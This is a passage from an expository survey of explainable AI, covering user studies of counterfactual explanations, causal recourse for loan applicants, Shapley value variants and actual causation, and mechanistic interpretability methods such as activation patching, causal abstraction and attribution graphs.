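| Interval counterfactuals | −0.164 (p < 0.05) | No significant difference | Significantly more often |

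The paper reports no significant differences between the types of explanation, and the interval and point groups differ by only 0.041, although the abstract claims that intervals are superior. The paper also treats smaller price errors as evidence that people understood the model. In the second block, which tests understanding more directly, no group predicted the model better than people who had received no explanation. Intervals seem to have helped people use the predictions they were shown without teaching them to anticipate new ones.

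Choosing the model more often was probably sensible on average, because participants tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed it. But reliance is well placed only if people follow the model where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong, and Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy to test this. In trials that hid three of the ten features, the interval group no longer chose the model more often than the other groups, and all groups chose it more than half the time.

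The two experiments may have had different results because their tasks differed. People who see a range of acceptable loan applications can directly answer many questions about what else the bank would accept. An explanation of one house's price is little help in predicting the price of another with a different garden, location and year of construction.

### Predicting the model and changing its output

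Some evidence suggests that counterfactuals help people predict simpler models. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reports an experiment in which 127 people received explanations of automated decisions about drinking and driving. Some features were categories, such as gender or whether the person had a full stomach, and others were continuous, such as body weight. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, people understood the categories more accurately. This may be because a stomach is either full or empty, so a single counterfactual covers the only alternative, whereas it covers just one of many alternatives for a continuous feature such as income. Choudhury and colleagues report that in two later experiments by Warren, Byrne and Keane, with over 330 participants, people predicted the system more accurately with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or no explanation.

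How close a counterfactual is to the original input also matters. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), people learned an abstract task better from the closest counterfactuals than from ones chosen to be plausible. Yet both groups rated their understanding of the explanations similarly, averaging 3.98 for the closest counterfactuals and 4.12 for the plausible ones. The closest ones may have taught people more because they show more precisely where the model's output changes. A plausible counterfactual could still be better for an applicant who needs a realistic goal.

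Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested whether people can find a counterfactual themselves. Their 340 participants saw six features of a wine or a mushroom, which a small neural network classified as one of two types. They also learned a general explanation of the network, which was a list of weights like those in the loan formula, a decision tree with a threshold at each branch, or a mixture of the two. Participants first guessed the network's output in 40 trials, with feedback. In another 40, they had to change the output by moving the slider for a single feature.

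For the wines, people with weights succeeded in 43.6% of trials and people with a tree in only 26.8%, even though the tree's thresholds mark where the outcome changes. For the mushrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Interviews with 24 students had already suggested why the task is hard. Some students who were given weights divided the distance from the boundary by the weight of one feature. For the loan, this would be 1.4 / 0.1 = 14, or 14,000 euros more income. Others repeated a change they had made earlier, whether or not it suited the new case. The explanations also only approximated the network, agreeing with it in 90% of the cases shown, so a change that just crossed a threshold in the tree could fall short of the network's boundary.

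Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the general public would probably do worse. They did not test counterfactual explanations, but if people struggle to work out a successful change from a short description of the model, it makes sense to tell them the change directly.

Some interfaces let users adjust how the computer searches for counterfactuals. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tested this with 64 non-experts. One group could set how much each feature counted in the search and exclude features, as the loan applicant might tell the bank that their debt can't change. The computer varied these settings at random for another group and kept them fixed for the rest. Everyone could generate new counterfactuals as often as they liked.

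The groups explored the counterfactuals differently, but did not differ significantly in satisfaction or measured understanding of the model. People who controlled the settings reported the most mental effort and frustration, and people with fixed settings believed they understood the model best. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Other studies have found that interactive explanations help. Kölmel and colleagues cite one by Cheng and colleagues, in which sliders improved people's understanding of a student admissions model, although people took longer. Kölmel and colleagues suspect that interactive explanations help partly because people who can manipulate them may see more of what the model does. Their own study gave all groups equivalent information, which may be why control over the explanation made no difference to understanding.

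### What people prefer

Developers mostly evaluate counterfactuals with metrics such as sparsity and distance. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these metrics with the judgments of 167 people. They used 85 counterfactuals from models that classify mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Participants saw each counterfactual as a table with the changed values highlighted. Each person rated 12 of them, using a four-point scale for whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five ratings.

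Over all 85 counterfactuals, six of the metrics had almost no relation to this average, with correlations below 0.1 in size. The exception was the *trust score*:

distance to the nearest real cases with any other label / distance to the nearest real cases with the new label

If a changed loan application is 0.4 units from the nearest approved borrowers and 0.6 from the nearest refused ones, its trust score is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Trust scores had a correlation of 0.31 with the ratings, so they account for about 9% of the variation in the ratings.

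Some correlations were stronger within single datasets, but they were inconsistent from one dataset to another. One metric measures how unrelated the changed features are to one another, and its correlation with the ratings was negative for mushrooms and positive for obesity. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted few and small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. They may have this backwards, because 1 on their scale meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. The two correlations have opposite signs whichever way the scale runs.

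Even the best type of statistical model combining the metrics predicted the ratings worse, on average, than guessing the mean rating every time. However, the study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so it could have missed moderate relationships.

Standard metrics may do poorly because people disagree about which changes are hard. Choudhury and colleagues interviewed 41 people twice to learn their individual preferences. In the first interview, each person chose between two counterfactuals in 25 loan scenarios. The researchers used these choices to fit a *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each feature i a strength β_i, such that

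probability of preferring to change i rather than j = e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j))

If income has a strength of 1 and debt a strength of 0, the person would rather change income in 73% of comparisons. Each feature's weight in that person's distance is the negative of its strength, −β_i, so features they would rather change count for less.

In the second interview, people chose a counterfactual that was nearer by their own weights over one that was nearer by the ordinary distance 80.2% of the time. They also had limits on the changes they would accept. For example, one participant ruled out income increases of more than 20% because these would require a new job. People chose round numbers over exact ones about half the time, so rounding had no effect.

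This is good evidence that personal weights capture preferences. The 84.37% accuracy for weights combined with limits is less reliable, because it represents only 27 correct predictions out of 32, on the same data the researchers used to develop the method.

Some people find counterfactuals confusing. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants judged loan applications with the help of an AI. Those who received counterfactuals understood the AI's information less well than those who received no explanation, and understood the explanation less well than those who received one based on features. All groups understood the loan data about equally well.

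A plain statement of the cause may be easier to follow than a counterfactual. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six scenes in which an automated home or office did something confusing, and asked them to rank a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation for each. In one scene, the lights are at 70% brightness. The causal explanation is that only one person is in the room, and the counterfactual is that the lights would be at 100% if a device were connected to the projector.

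Neither causal nor counterfactual explanations were a clear favourite. People tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation. They rated the language of the causal explanations as much clearer, at 4.24 against 2.94. This may partly reflect clumsy wording, because the software built its counterfactuals from a fixed template that produced sentences such as "The blinds would be rolled down completely if the plant lights were not off." People rated the content of the counterfactuals as slightly more useful, at 3.65 against 3.53, but with 17 participants, all of them personal contacts, that difference could easily be chance. Trapp and colleagues did not test whether either type helped people predict or control the building.

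## Causes in the model and causes in the world

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that their income caused the refusal. This can be a claim about the model, that a different number in the income field would have produced a different output. It can also be a claim about the world, that if the applicant earned a different income, other things about them would change too, such as their debt, their time in the job or whether they repay. Anyone with access to the software can check the claim about the model by typing in 44 instead of 30, but this doesn't test the claim about the world, because it doesn't change what the applicant earns.

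*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes the difference explicit by treating a person's true features and the inputs the computer receives as separate variables. The two normally have the same values. But if a clerk mistakenly enters 44 for someone who earns 30, the bank grants the loan even though the person's finances have not changed.

The two claims are easy to confuse. Anyone can read the loan formula, but it doesn't show what makes people repay. Yet Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list as one benefit of interpretability that it can guarantee an "underlying truthful causality" in a model's reasoning.

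### Structural causal models and interventions

Claims about the world need a model of the world. A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with equations that state how the value of one variable results from the values of others. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, gives a small example about lending:

savings = 0.3 × income + initial deposit

safety deposit box = yes, if savings are above 1,000,000

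loan = yes, if income + 5 × savings is above 225,000

Income and the initial deposit come from outside these equations. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with that value and leaving all other equations unchanged. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, writes the intervention as do(X = x).

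The outcome when we set a value can differ from the outcome when we only observe it. Everyone who has a safety deposit box in this example gets a loan, because only people with savings above a million have one. But someone who rents a box on the bank's advice will have the same savings as before, and the third equation doesn't include boxes, so the box won't affect the loan decision. Suppose the bank replaces that equation with a program trained on its records, and the program has learned to approve anyone with a box. The same person would then get the loan. The box would be a cause of the program's output, but it still wouldn't affect the person's savings.

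A structural causal model can also answer questions about one particular person. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, consider an applicant with a salary of 75,000 dollars and savings of 25,000, who falls short of the 225,000 by 25,000. To find out what would have happened with a salary of 85,000, they follow three steps that Pearl and colleagues proposed:

1. *Abduction* uses the person's data to work out the values that come from outside the equations. Savings of 25,000 on a salary of 75,000 imply an initial deposit of 2,500.
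2. *Action* carries out the intervention, here by setting the salary to 85,000.
3. *Prediction* recalculates everything else. Savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the total comes to 225,000.

A raise of just over 10,000 dollars is therefore enough. A method that treats salary and savings as independent would have required 25,000 dollars more in salary or 5,000 more in savings.

### Recourse when one change brings others

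In that example the side effect of the raise helped the applicant. For the applicant with an income of 30,000 euros it can do the opposite. The nearest counterfactual was an income of 44,000 with everything else unchanged. If the applicant reaches 44,000 by moving to a new employer, their years in the job fall to 0:

| Action (debt stays at 10) | Income | Years in the job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
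| Raise from the present employer | 44 | 2 | 0 | Granted |
| New employer | 44 | 0 | −0.6 | Refused |
| New employer, better paid | 50 | 0 | 0 | Granted |
| New employer, two years later | 44 | 2 | 0 | Granted |

The counterfactual is still true, but an applicant who changes employer needs 50,000, or has to wait two years before applying again.

*Recourse* means actions that a person can take to get a better decision. Karimi and colleagues argue that methods for recourse should search for actions instead of for the nearest acceptable input. With A for a set of interventions, the problem becomes

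minimise cost(A), subject to f(x_A) ≠ f(x)

where x_A is the person's data after the interventions and everything that follows from them. The cost covers only what the person does. In the salary example, the raise changes two features and so takes the applicant further from their original data than saving 5,000 dollars more would. It costs only about half as much, because the extra savings follow by themselves.

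Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the input it describes only if the changed features affect no others. Otherwise, the person also has to keep the affected features from changing, which takes effort that the usual distance measure doesn't include. The loan applicant would have to persuade a new employer to recognise their two years in the old job, and persuade the bank to accept that.

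They also tried their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who had asked to borrow 1,938 dollars over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual was to be six years older. Their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing 800 dollars less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. They estimated that this would take 42% less effort. For 50 people whom the model had classed as risky, actions based on the nearest counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than those their method recommended when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

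These percentages depend on the causal model being right. Karimi and colleagues assumed which features affect which, estimated the equations by linear regression, and then used the same equations to predict each action's effects. The results show how much effort people could save if the bank knew the true equations, but not that anyone who followed the advice would get the loan.

A bank that wanted to give such advice would also have to decide how each action works. Someone who borrows money from their family adds to their savings and goes on saving from their salary. This is an *additive* intervention, which keeps the savings equation. Setting savings to a fixed amount would delete the equation, as if the person had stopped saving. Some features, such as a credit score, can't be set directly but change in response to salary and savings. A new job is harder to represent because one action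 sets both income and years in the job. Karimi and colleagues left such cases to later work.

Beckers adds that people need to know what they must not interfere with. Suppose an applicant has an income of 50,000 and made an initial deposit of 25,000. Their savings are then 40,000 and the total is 250,000, so the bank would grant the loan. If they are told only that their income and deposit are sufficient, they may conclude that they can spend 20,000 of their savings before applying, which would lower the total to 150,000. Beckers therefore includes in each explanation the variables that must keep following their usual equations. For the raise to 85,000, the explanation would say that the applicant must keep saving as before. This advice is useful and easy to put in a letter, but Beckers assumes that a complete causal model is available and admits that such models are hard to obtain.

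Even with a complete model of how features affect one another, recourse secures the loan but doesn't make the applicant a better borrower. Someone who turns down a job paying 44,000 and stays at 30,000 will qualify after another 4.67 years, while someone who accepts the job will be refused for the next two years. Yet the person who moved might well find it easier to repay. The bank can't tell from its formula, which was fitted to predict repayment and not to identify what causes it.

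### Shapley values

The same question arises for attributions. For the loan formula, the simplest attribution was weight times value, which gave income +3.0 points. This implicitly compares the applicant with someone who has no income. Janzing and colleagues point out that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes no sense until one specifies what the input could have been instead.

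Shapley values use an explicit comparison. Let v(T) be the model's output when only the features in the set T have the applicant's values and the rest take reference values. Adding feature i to T changes the output by v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T). This change can depend on which features are already in T, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the n features could be added:

φ_i = sum over sets T without i of [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

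The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. The Shapley values of all features add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference output.

In the loan formula, no feature changes the effect of another, so the order makes no difference and each Shapley value is weight × (value − reference value). If the reference is the average borrower who just passes, the Shapley values are the same shortfalls that determined the principal reason: −0.3 for income, −0.8 for debt and −0.3 for years in the job. Income has changed from the largest positive contribution to a small negative one, although the applicant and the formula are the same. Both numbers are correct, but the applicant can't interpret either one unless the bank also gives its reference.

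### Conditional and interventional versions

The reference is usually the whole population, and the computer averages over the features it leaves out. There are two ways to take this average, and they can give different attributions when features are related.

Suppose a program takes two yes-or-no inputs: whether an applicant has a permanent contract and whether they have a company pension. Half of all applicants have both and the other half have neither, so the two inputs are always equal. The program ignores the pension and outputs 1 for a permanent contract and 0 otherwise. How much did each input contribute to the output for an applicant who has both?

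The *conditional* version averages over people who share the known features. If the only known feature is that the applicant has a pension, everyone in that group also has a permanent contract, so the expected output is 1. The *interventional* version sets the pension entry to 1 and draws the contract entry from the whole population, which gives an expected output of 0.5.

| Known features | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
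|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contract | 1 | 1 |
| Pension | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two features can be added in either order. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first raises the output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. In the interventional version, the contract raises the output by 0.5 in both orders and the pension adds nothing, so their values are 0.5 and 0.

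This example is adapted from a more abstract one by Janzing and colleagues, who argue for the interventional version. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how those features affect one another in the people it describes. Measuring the effect of one input requires setting it while the others keep their usual distribution, as the interventional average does. The conditional version can give credit to a feature the program never uses, so a nonzero value doesn't show that the feature affects the program's output.

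Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional average. Because that average is hard to compute, their software approximated it by treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional average instead. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional average is the correct one, and they criticise later researchers for trying to make the software match the original definition.

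They also tested both versions on linear functions, using simulated data and smartphone measurements of human movement. The interventional values came closer to the correct attribution, which the researchers had defined as weight × (value − average). The interventional version gives exactly this quantity for any linear function. The tests therefore confirm that the software computes it and that conditional values can differ greatly from it, but they can't establish which quantity people should want.

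The argument for the conditional version is that a feature can matter through the information it carries, even if the program doesn't use it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes Adler and colleagues as holding this view in a dispute about "indirect influence". The view appeals to auditors because a bank could remove ethnicity from its formula but keep postcodes that largely reveal it. The interventional version would always give ethnicity a value of zero, while the conditional version could reveal the connection.

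The interventional version also requires outputs for inputs that don't occur. Averaging over contracts while the pension entry is 1 means running the model on an applicant with a pension and no permanent contract. This is harmless for a program with one simple rule, but a neural network trained without such applicants may return an arbitrary output, which then enters the attribution. The conditional version avoids this problem but requires estimating how all the features are related, which is difficult when there are many.

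A second program could use the pension and ignore the contract, yet make the same decision as the first for every real applicant. The conditional version gives both programs the same attribution, while the interventional version reverses the values for the second program. A developer who has to repair one of the programs needs to know about this reversal, because changing the contract entry will affect only one of them. A researcher who wants to know which applicants get loans does not need this information.

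*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the two versions as answers to different questions and asks researchers to name the one they report. This seems right, provided that the bank's letter claims only what the reported version supports. Only the interventional version supports the claim that a feature caused the program's output.

Neither version estimates what would happen if a person changed. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version that takes causal relationships among features into account and splits each feature's effect into a direct and an indirect part. In the example, the values would depend on why permanent contracts and pensions occur together. If employers enrol everyone with a permanent contract in the pension, the contract gets 0.5 and the pension gets 0, because joining a pension scheme wouldn't change the contract. If employers instead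 gave a permanent contract to anyone who joined the scheme, each feature would get 0.25, and the pension's share would be entirely indirect. The bank's records would look the same in both cases, so the causal knowledge has to come from another source.

### Two flags and one refusal

Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened *but for* a particular act. Counterfactual explanations apply the same test to features, but the test fails when there is more than one sufficient reason.

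Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a missed payment or an unverified address, and an applicant has both flags. The bank would still have refused if only one flag had been present, so neither passes the but-for test, although nothing else could have caused the refusal. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Shapley values computed against an applicant with no flags give each flag half the credit for the refusal, even though clearing only one would not change the decision.

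Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed a more flexible test. In its most recent version, which Beckers restates, a set of features X is a cause of the outcome if changing X would change the outcome while some other variables W, the *witness*, stay at their actual values. X must also contain only features needed to meet this condition. In the example with two flags, neither flag is a cause by itself, whatever the witness, because the refusal remains when the other flag stays at its actual value. The pair is the cause, and each flag is part of it. An earlier version also allowed variables in W to take values they didn't actually have. One could therefore suppose that the address was verified, and each flag then counted as a cause.

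The witness is useful when one reason pre-empts another. Suppose the software checks for missed payments first, and checks the address only if it finds none. It refuses the applicant at the first check and never reaches the second. Without the missed payment, the address check would have led to a refusal, so the but-for test again finds no single cause. Halpern and Pearl's test holds fixed the fact that the address check did not produce a refusal. Removing the missed payment then removes the refusal, so the missed payment, not the address, is the cause. The software makes the same decision as the simpler rule for every applicant. It differs only in the steps between input and output, which neither Shapley values nor a counterfactual explanation would reveal.

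Beckers defines causes in terms of explanations that people can act on. A *sufficient explanation* gives values that guarantee the outcome, and a good one contains nothing unnecessary. A value is an *actual cause*, compared with some alternative, if it belongs to a good sufficient explanation that would not be at least as good with the alternative in its place. Under the simple rule, the missed payment alone guarantees refusal and its absence doesn't, so the missed payment is an actual cause. The unverified address is also an actual cause, by the same reasoning.

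The comparison with an alternative excludes some odd causes. If a fire sets off the sprinklers and they put it out, the fire and the working sprinklers together guarantee that the building survives. But without a fire, the building would be guaranteed to survive even if the sprinklers didn't work, so Beckers doesn't count the fire as a cause of its survival.

Beckers applies the definition to discrimination in hiring. Either of two recruiters can reject a candidate. One rejects everyone who is religious, and the other rejects everyone who isn't. A religious candidate would also have been rejected if they hadn't been religious, so the process passes a standard fairness test based on whether the outcome would change. On Beckers's definition, the candidate's religion caused the rejection through the first recruiter, and the process is unfair.

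I don't expect one definition to serve every reader of a refusal letter. In the two-flag case, the applicant has to clear both flags, while an auditor who suspects that one flag is unlawful needs to know that it was enough by itself for a refusal.

### Whether people take explanations for causes

Some people misunderstand even what attributions show about the model. In the interviews by Xuan and colleagues, four of the nine participants treated the sign and size of a feature's contribution as evidence of how changing the feature would affect the score, and three used the signs to decide what the applicant should change. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". By this reasoning, the loan applicant, whose debt contributes negatively, should borrow more.

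These participants had no trouble reading the charts, and *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found a similar pattern among 200 people who saw one of several kinds of explanation. Those 200 people were significantly more likely to understand the information stated in a feature importance explanation than in a counterfactual or a description of the model's architecture. But feature importance also misled them more about what it left unstated, and the people who misinterpreted explanations were overconfident.

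Participants in both studies answered questions about the model. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked about the world instead, and used counterfactuals rather than attributions. Their 93 participants advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise salaries (an advanced degree), some are more likely to result from a high salary (a penthouse apartment), and some are irrelevant (an office plant). One group heard nothing about AI. A second was told that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The third was also given a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

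All participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend each change to Tom. People who saw counterfactuals gave significantly higher ratings than people who saw only the prediction (p < 0.001), while seeing the prediction alone made no significant difference (p = 0.74). Participants also rated how well each factor went together with a high salary, and the counterfactuals made no significant difference to these ratings (p = 0.36). Tešić and Hahn infer that the counterfactuals changed people's beliefs about causes, not just about correlations.

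The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings, and it didn't appear for education and employment sector, which people already believed to affect salaries. With about 31 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in beliefs about correlation. Recommendations are also an indirect measure of causal beliefs. Still, the AI system in the story only predicted salaries and couldn't raise them, so its explanation gave people no good reason to recommend an office plant more strongly.

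A second experiment with 271 people repeated the result and tested a remedy. Half the participants read a note that a factor correlated with higher salary doesn't necessarily cause it. For people who saw counterfactuals, the note added that the explanations were also about correlations. This version significantly lowered their recommendations (p = 0.01), to about the level of people who had seen a prediction without an explanation. Their ratings still differed significantly from those of people who had heard nothing about an AI system.

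Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, go further and call explanations based on non-causal relationships, such as measures of input influence, "of dubious honesty" when companies show them to end users. They argue that models trained on ordinary data hardly ever reflect causal relationships, because unmeasured factors affect both the inputs and the outcome. This objection is fair when a bank presents an attribution as advice on how to become a better borrower, but too strong when the bank says only what its program did with the numbers, since an interventional attribution does measure a causal effect on the program's output. The bank could make the difference clear by writing "the debt you entered lowered your score by 0.8 points, compared with borrowers who just pass" instead of "your debt makes you a risk".

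## Causal structure inside a neural network

An attribution can show that the debt an applicant entered lowered the score, but not the steps by which it did so. The loan formula has hardly any steps, because it only multiplies and adds. A neural network computes many intermediate numbers between input and output. These are its *activations*, the values its units, or neurons, take for a particular input. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layers before it.

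A network is a structural causal model with equations that anyone who has the weights can read. An activation causes an output if changing the activation, while the rest of the network runs as usual, changes the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network in this sense, since they can measure and change every number in it exactly. But nobody can understand a decision from millions of multiplications. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the search for a simpler description that is still true of the computation.

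### Information that a network holds but does not use

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a small network that has two units in its middle layer:

h₁ = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt

h₂ = 1 if the applicant lives in the city centre, otherwise 0

score = h₁ + 0 × h₂ − 1

An auditor can train a *probe*, a second small model that predicts from these activations where an applicant lives. It will be right every time, because h₂ contains the answer. But changing h₂ from 0 to 1 doesn't change any score, so the network doesn't use this information.

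A probe might also predict the address from h₁ alone, because if people in the city centre earn more, a high h₁ makes it likely that the applicant lives there. The score depends on h₁, but only because of income and debt. To find out whether the network uses the address, the auditor has to intervene on the address and see whether the score changes.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a large network, a single neuron is rarely a good unit to intervene on, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many of them (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

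A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo this. It is a separate network that rewrites the activations x as a list z, which is much longer than x but has few entries above zero, and then rebuilds x from z. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty for active entries of z)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ sets how much sparsity counts. Suppose two neurons both have the value 2, and the autoencoder has learned three patterns: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It can rebuild (2, 2) from the first two patterns together or from the third alone. The penalty favours the third.

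Interpretability researchers call the entries of z *features*, but "internal features" is less confusing, since they are not items of the input like income. To label one, researchers read the texts on which it is most active. They can then suppress or raise its value and convert the result back into neuron values. But the penalty relies on an assumption about how networks store information, and the network may have computed the first two patterns separately.

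Internal features alone also don't explain an output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that features describe activations in isolation, while many behaviours come from components interacting across layers. A group of components and connections that together produce a behaviour is called a *circuit*.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular part of a network carries information that an output depends on. For example, a language model might complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The experimenter then needs a second, *corrupted* prompt that changes the answer, such as the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

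1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations. The model's raw score for "Austin" is 4.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. The score for "Austin" is 0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, or one group of them, with the values saved in step 1. Let the later layers compute as usual. The score is now 3.
4. Calculate the share of the effect that the patch restored:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 75%

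The experimenter repeats steps 3 and 4 for other layers and positions in the text. The two prompts have to line up word for word, so *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from garbled input, drops pairs that differ in length.

If information passes through one part and then another, patching either may restore 75%, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. A share of 75% therefore doesn't mean that the part produces three quarters of the effect. Patching the city name at the start restores everything only because it undoes the change to the prompt. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes the method as showing where a signal takes effect, and that place may only pass on or combine signals from elsewhere.

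Experimenters can also patch corrupted values into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that this tests whether a part is necessary for the behaviour, whereas patching clean values into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the bank's network has one unit for the missed payment and one for the unverified address, either of which can trigger a refusal, and an applicant has both flags. An experimenter who only patched corrupted values into the clean run, one unit at a time, would still see a refusal each time and conclude that neither unit mattered.

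### Causal abstraction

Patching locates a cause but doesn't show what the network computes there. To test that, researchers can write down a simple algorithm and check whether the network's internal steps correspond to it. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if intervening on its steps has the same effects as intervening on the matching parts of the network. Geiger and others developed the test for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

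Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs (a + b) × c. It might add a and b first, or it might calculate a × c and b × c and add the products. Its outputs are the same either way. A researcher who suspects that one group of neurons holds a + b can test this with an *interchange intervention*, which needs two inputs:

- The *base* is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 9.
- The *source* is (4, 5, 6), for which it outputs 54.

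The researcher runs the base but gives the suspected neurons the values they take for the source. What should come out depends on what those neurons hold:

| Content of the neurons | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 × 3 = 27 |
| a × c | 24 + 2 × 3 = 30 |
| a alone | (4 + 2) × 3 = 18 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

An output of 27 supports the first hypothesis. The researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs that produce the predicted output. If 92 of 100 pairs do, the accuracy is 92%, and the algorithm approximately describes the network.

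If the sum is spread over many neurons that also hold other information, researchers use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap one coordinate and convert the result back. A method called distributed alignment search learns such a map automatically. Geiger and colleagues describe activation patching, sparse autoencoders and several other methods as special cases of this framework. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same swaps during training to give a network the structure its designers want.

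Testing for causal structure requires a hypothesis, and the right one can be hard to guess. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network computes the last digit, 5, while others estimate the approximate sum, and together they give 95. A researcher who tested only for the school method of carrying the 1 would not have found this.

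### Attribution graphs: Dallas, Texas, Austin

Ameisen and colleagues found those paths with an *attribution graph*, which maps the steps behind one output without needing a starting hypothesis. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that the state is Texas, and it might also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

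To build the graph, the researchers first train a *replacement model*. The original language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers of neurons, which process it. The replacement model keeps the attention layers but replaces the neurons with internal features. The tool that finds these features resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces the neuron layers' output instead of their input. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement model had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each word or word fragment.

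For the prompt in question, the researchers add correction terms, called *error nodes*, that make up the difference between the replacement and the original. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. The direct effect of one internal feature on another is then

effect = activation of the first × weight between them

This is the same calculation as weight times value in the loan formula. The incoming effects on an internal feature add up to its input, just as the three contributions and the constant add up to the applicant's score.

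The full graph can have millions of connections. A program removes the parts that contribute little to the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes may still remain. Researchers explore them in an interactive viewer, where clicking on a node brings up more information about it. They then group related nodes by hand and draw a diagram with a few boxes and arrows. For the Dallas prompt, its main paths are:

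- "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin" → the output "Austin"
- "capital" → "say a capital" → "say Austin" → the output "Austin"

The full graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. In the most direct test, they suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". The two-step account predicts this answer, just as adding first predicts 27 in the arithmetic example.

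Similar tests have also supported graphs for less clear-cut questions. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a case in which the model reads about a pregnant patient with abdominal pain and headache and suggests what to ask next. When the researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, the model's leading suggestion changed to a symptom of a bile disorder, its alternative diagnosis.

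Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples success cases and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Other researchers can now check such results. Anthropic released its tools for openly available models in May 2025. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts a viewer for the graphs, reports replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the Dallas prompt with a small Google model. Researchers who group and label nodes by hand may see what they hope to find, so *ADAG* (2026) automates both steps and also tests the procedure on questions about state capitals.

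### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

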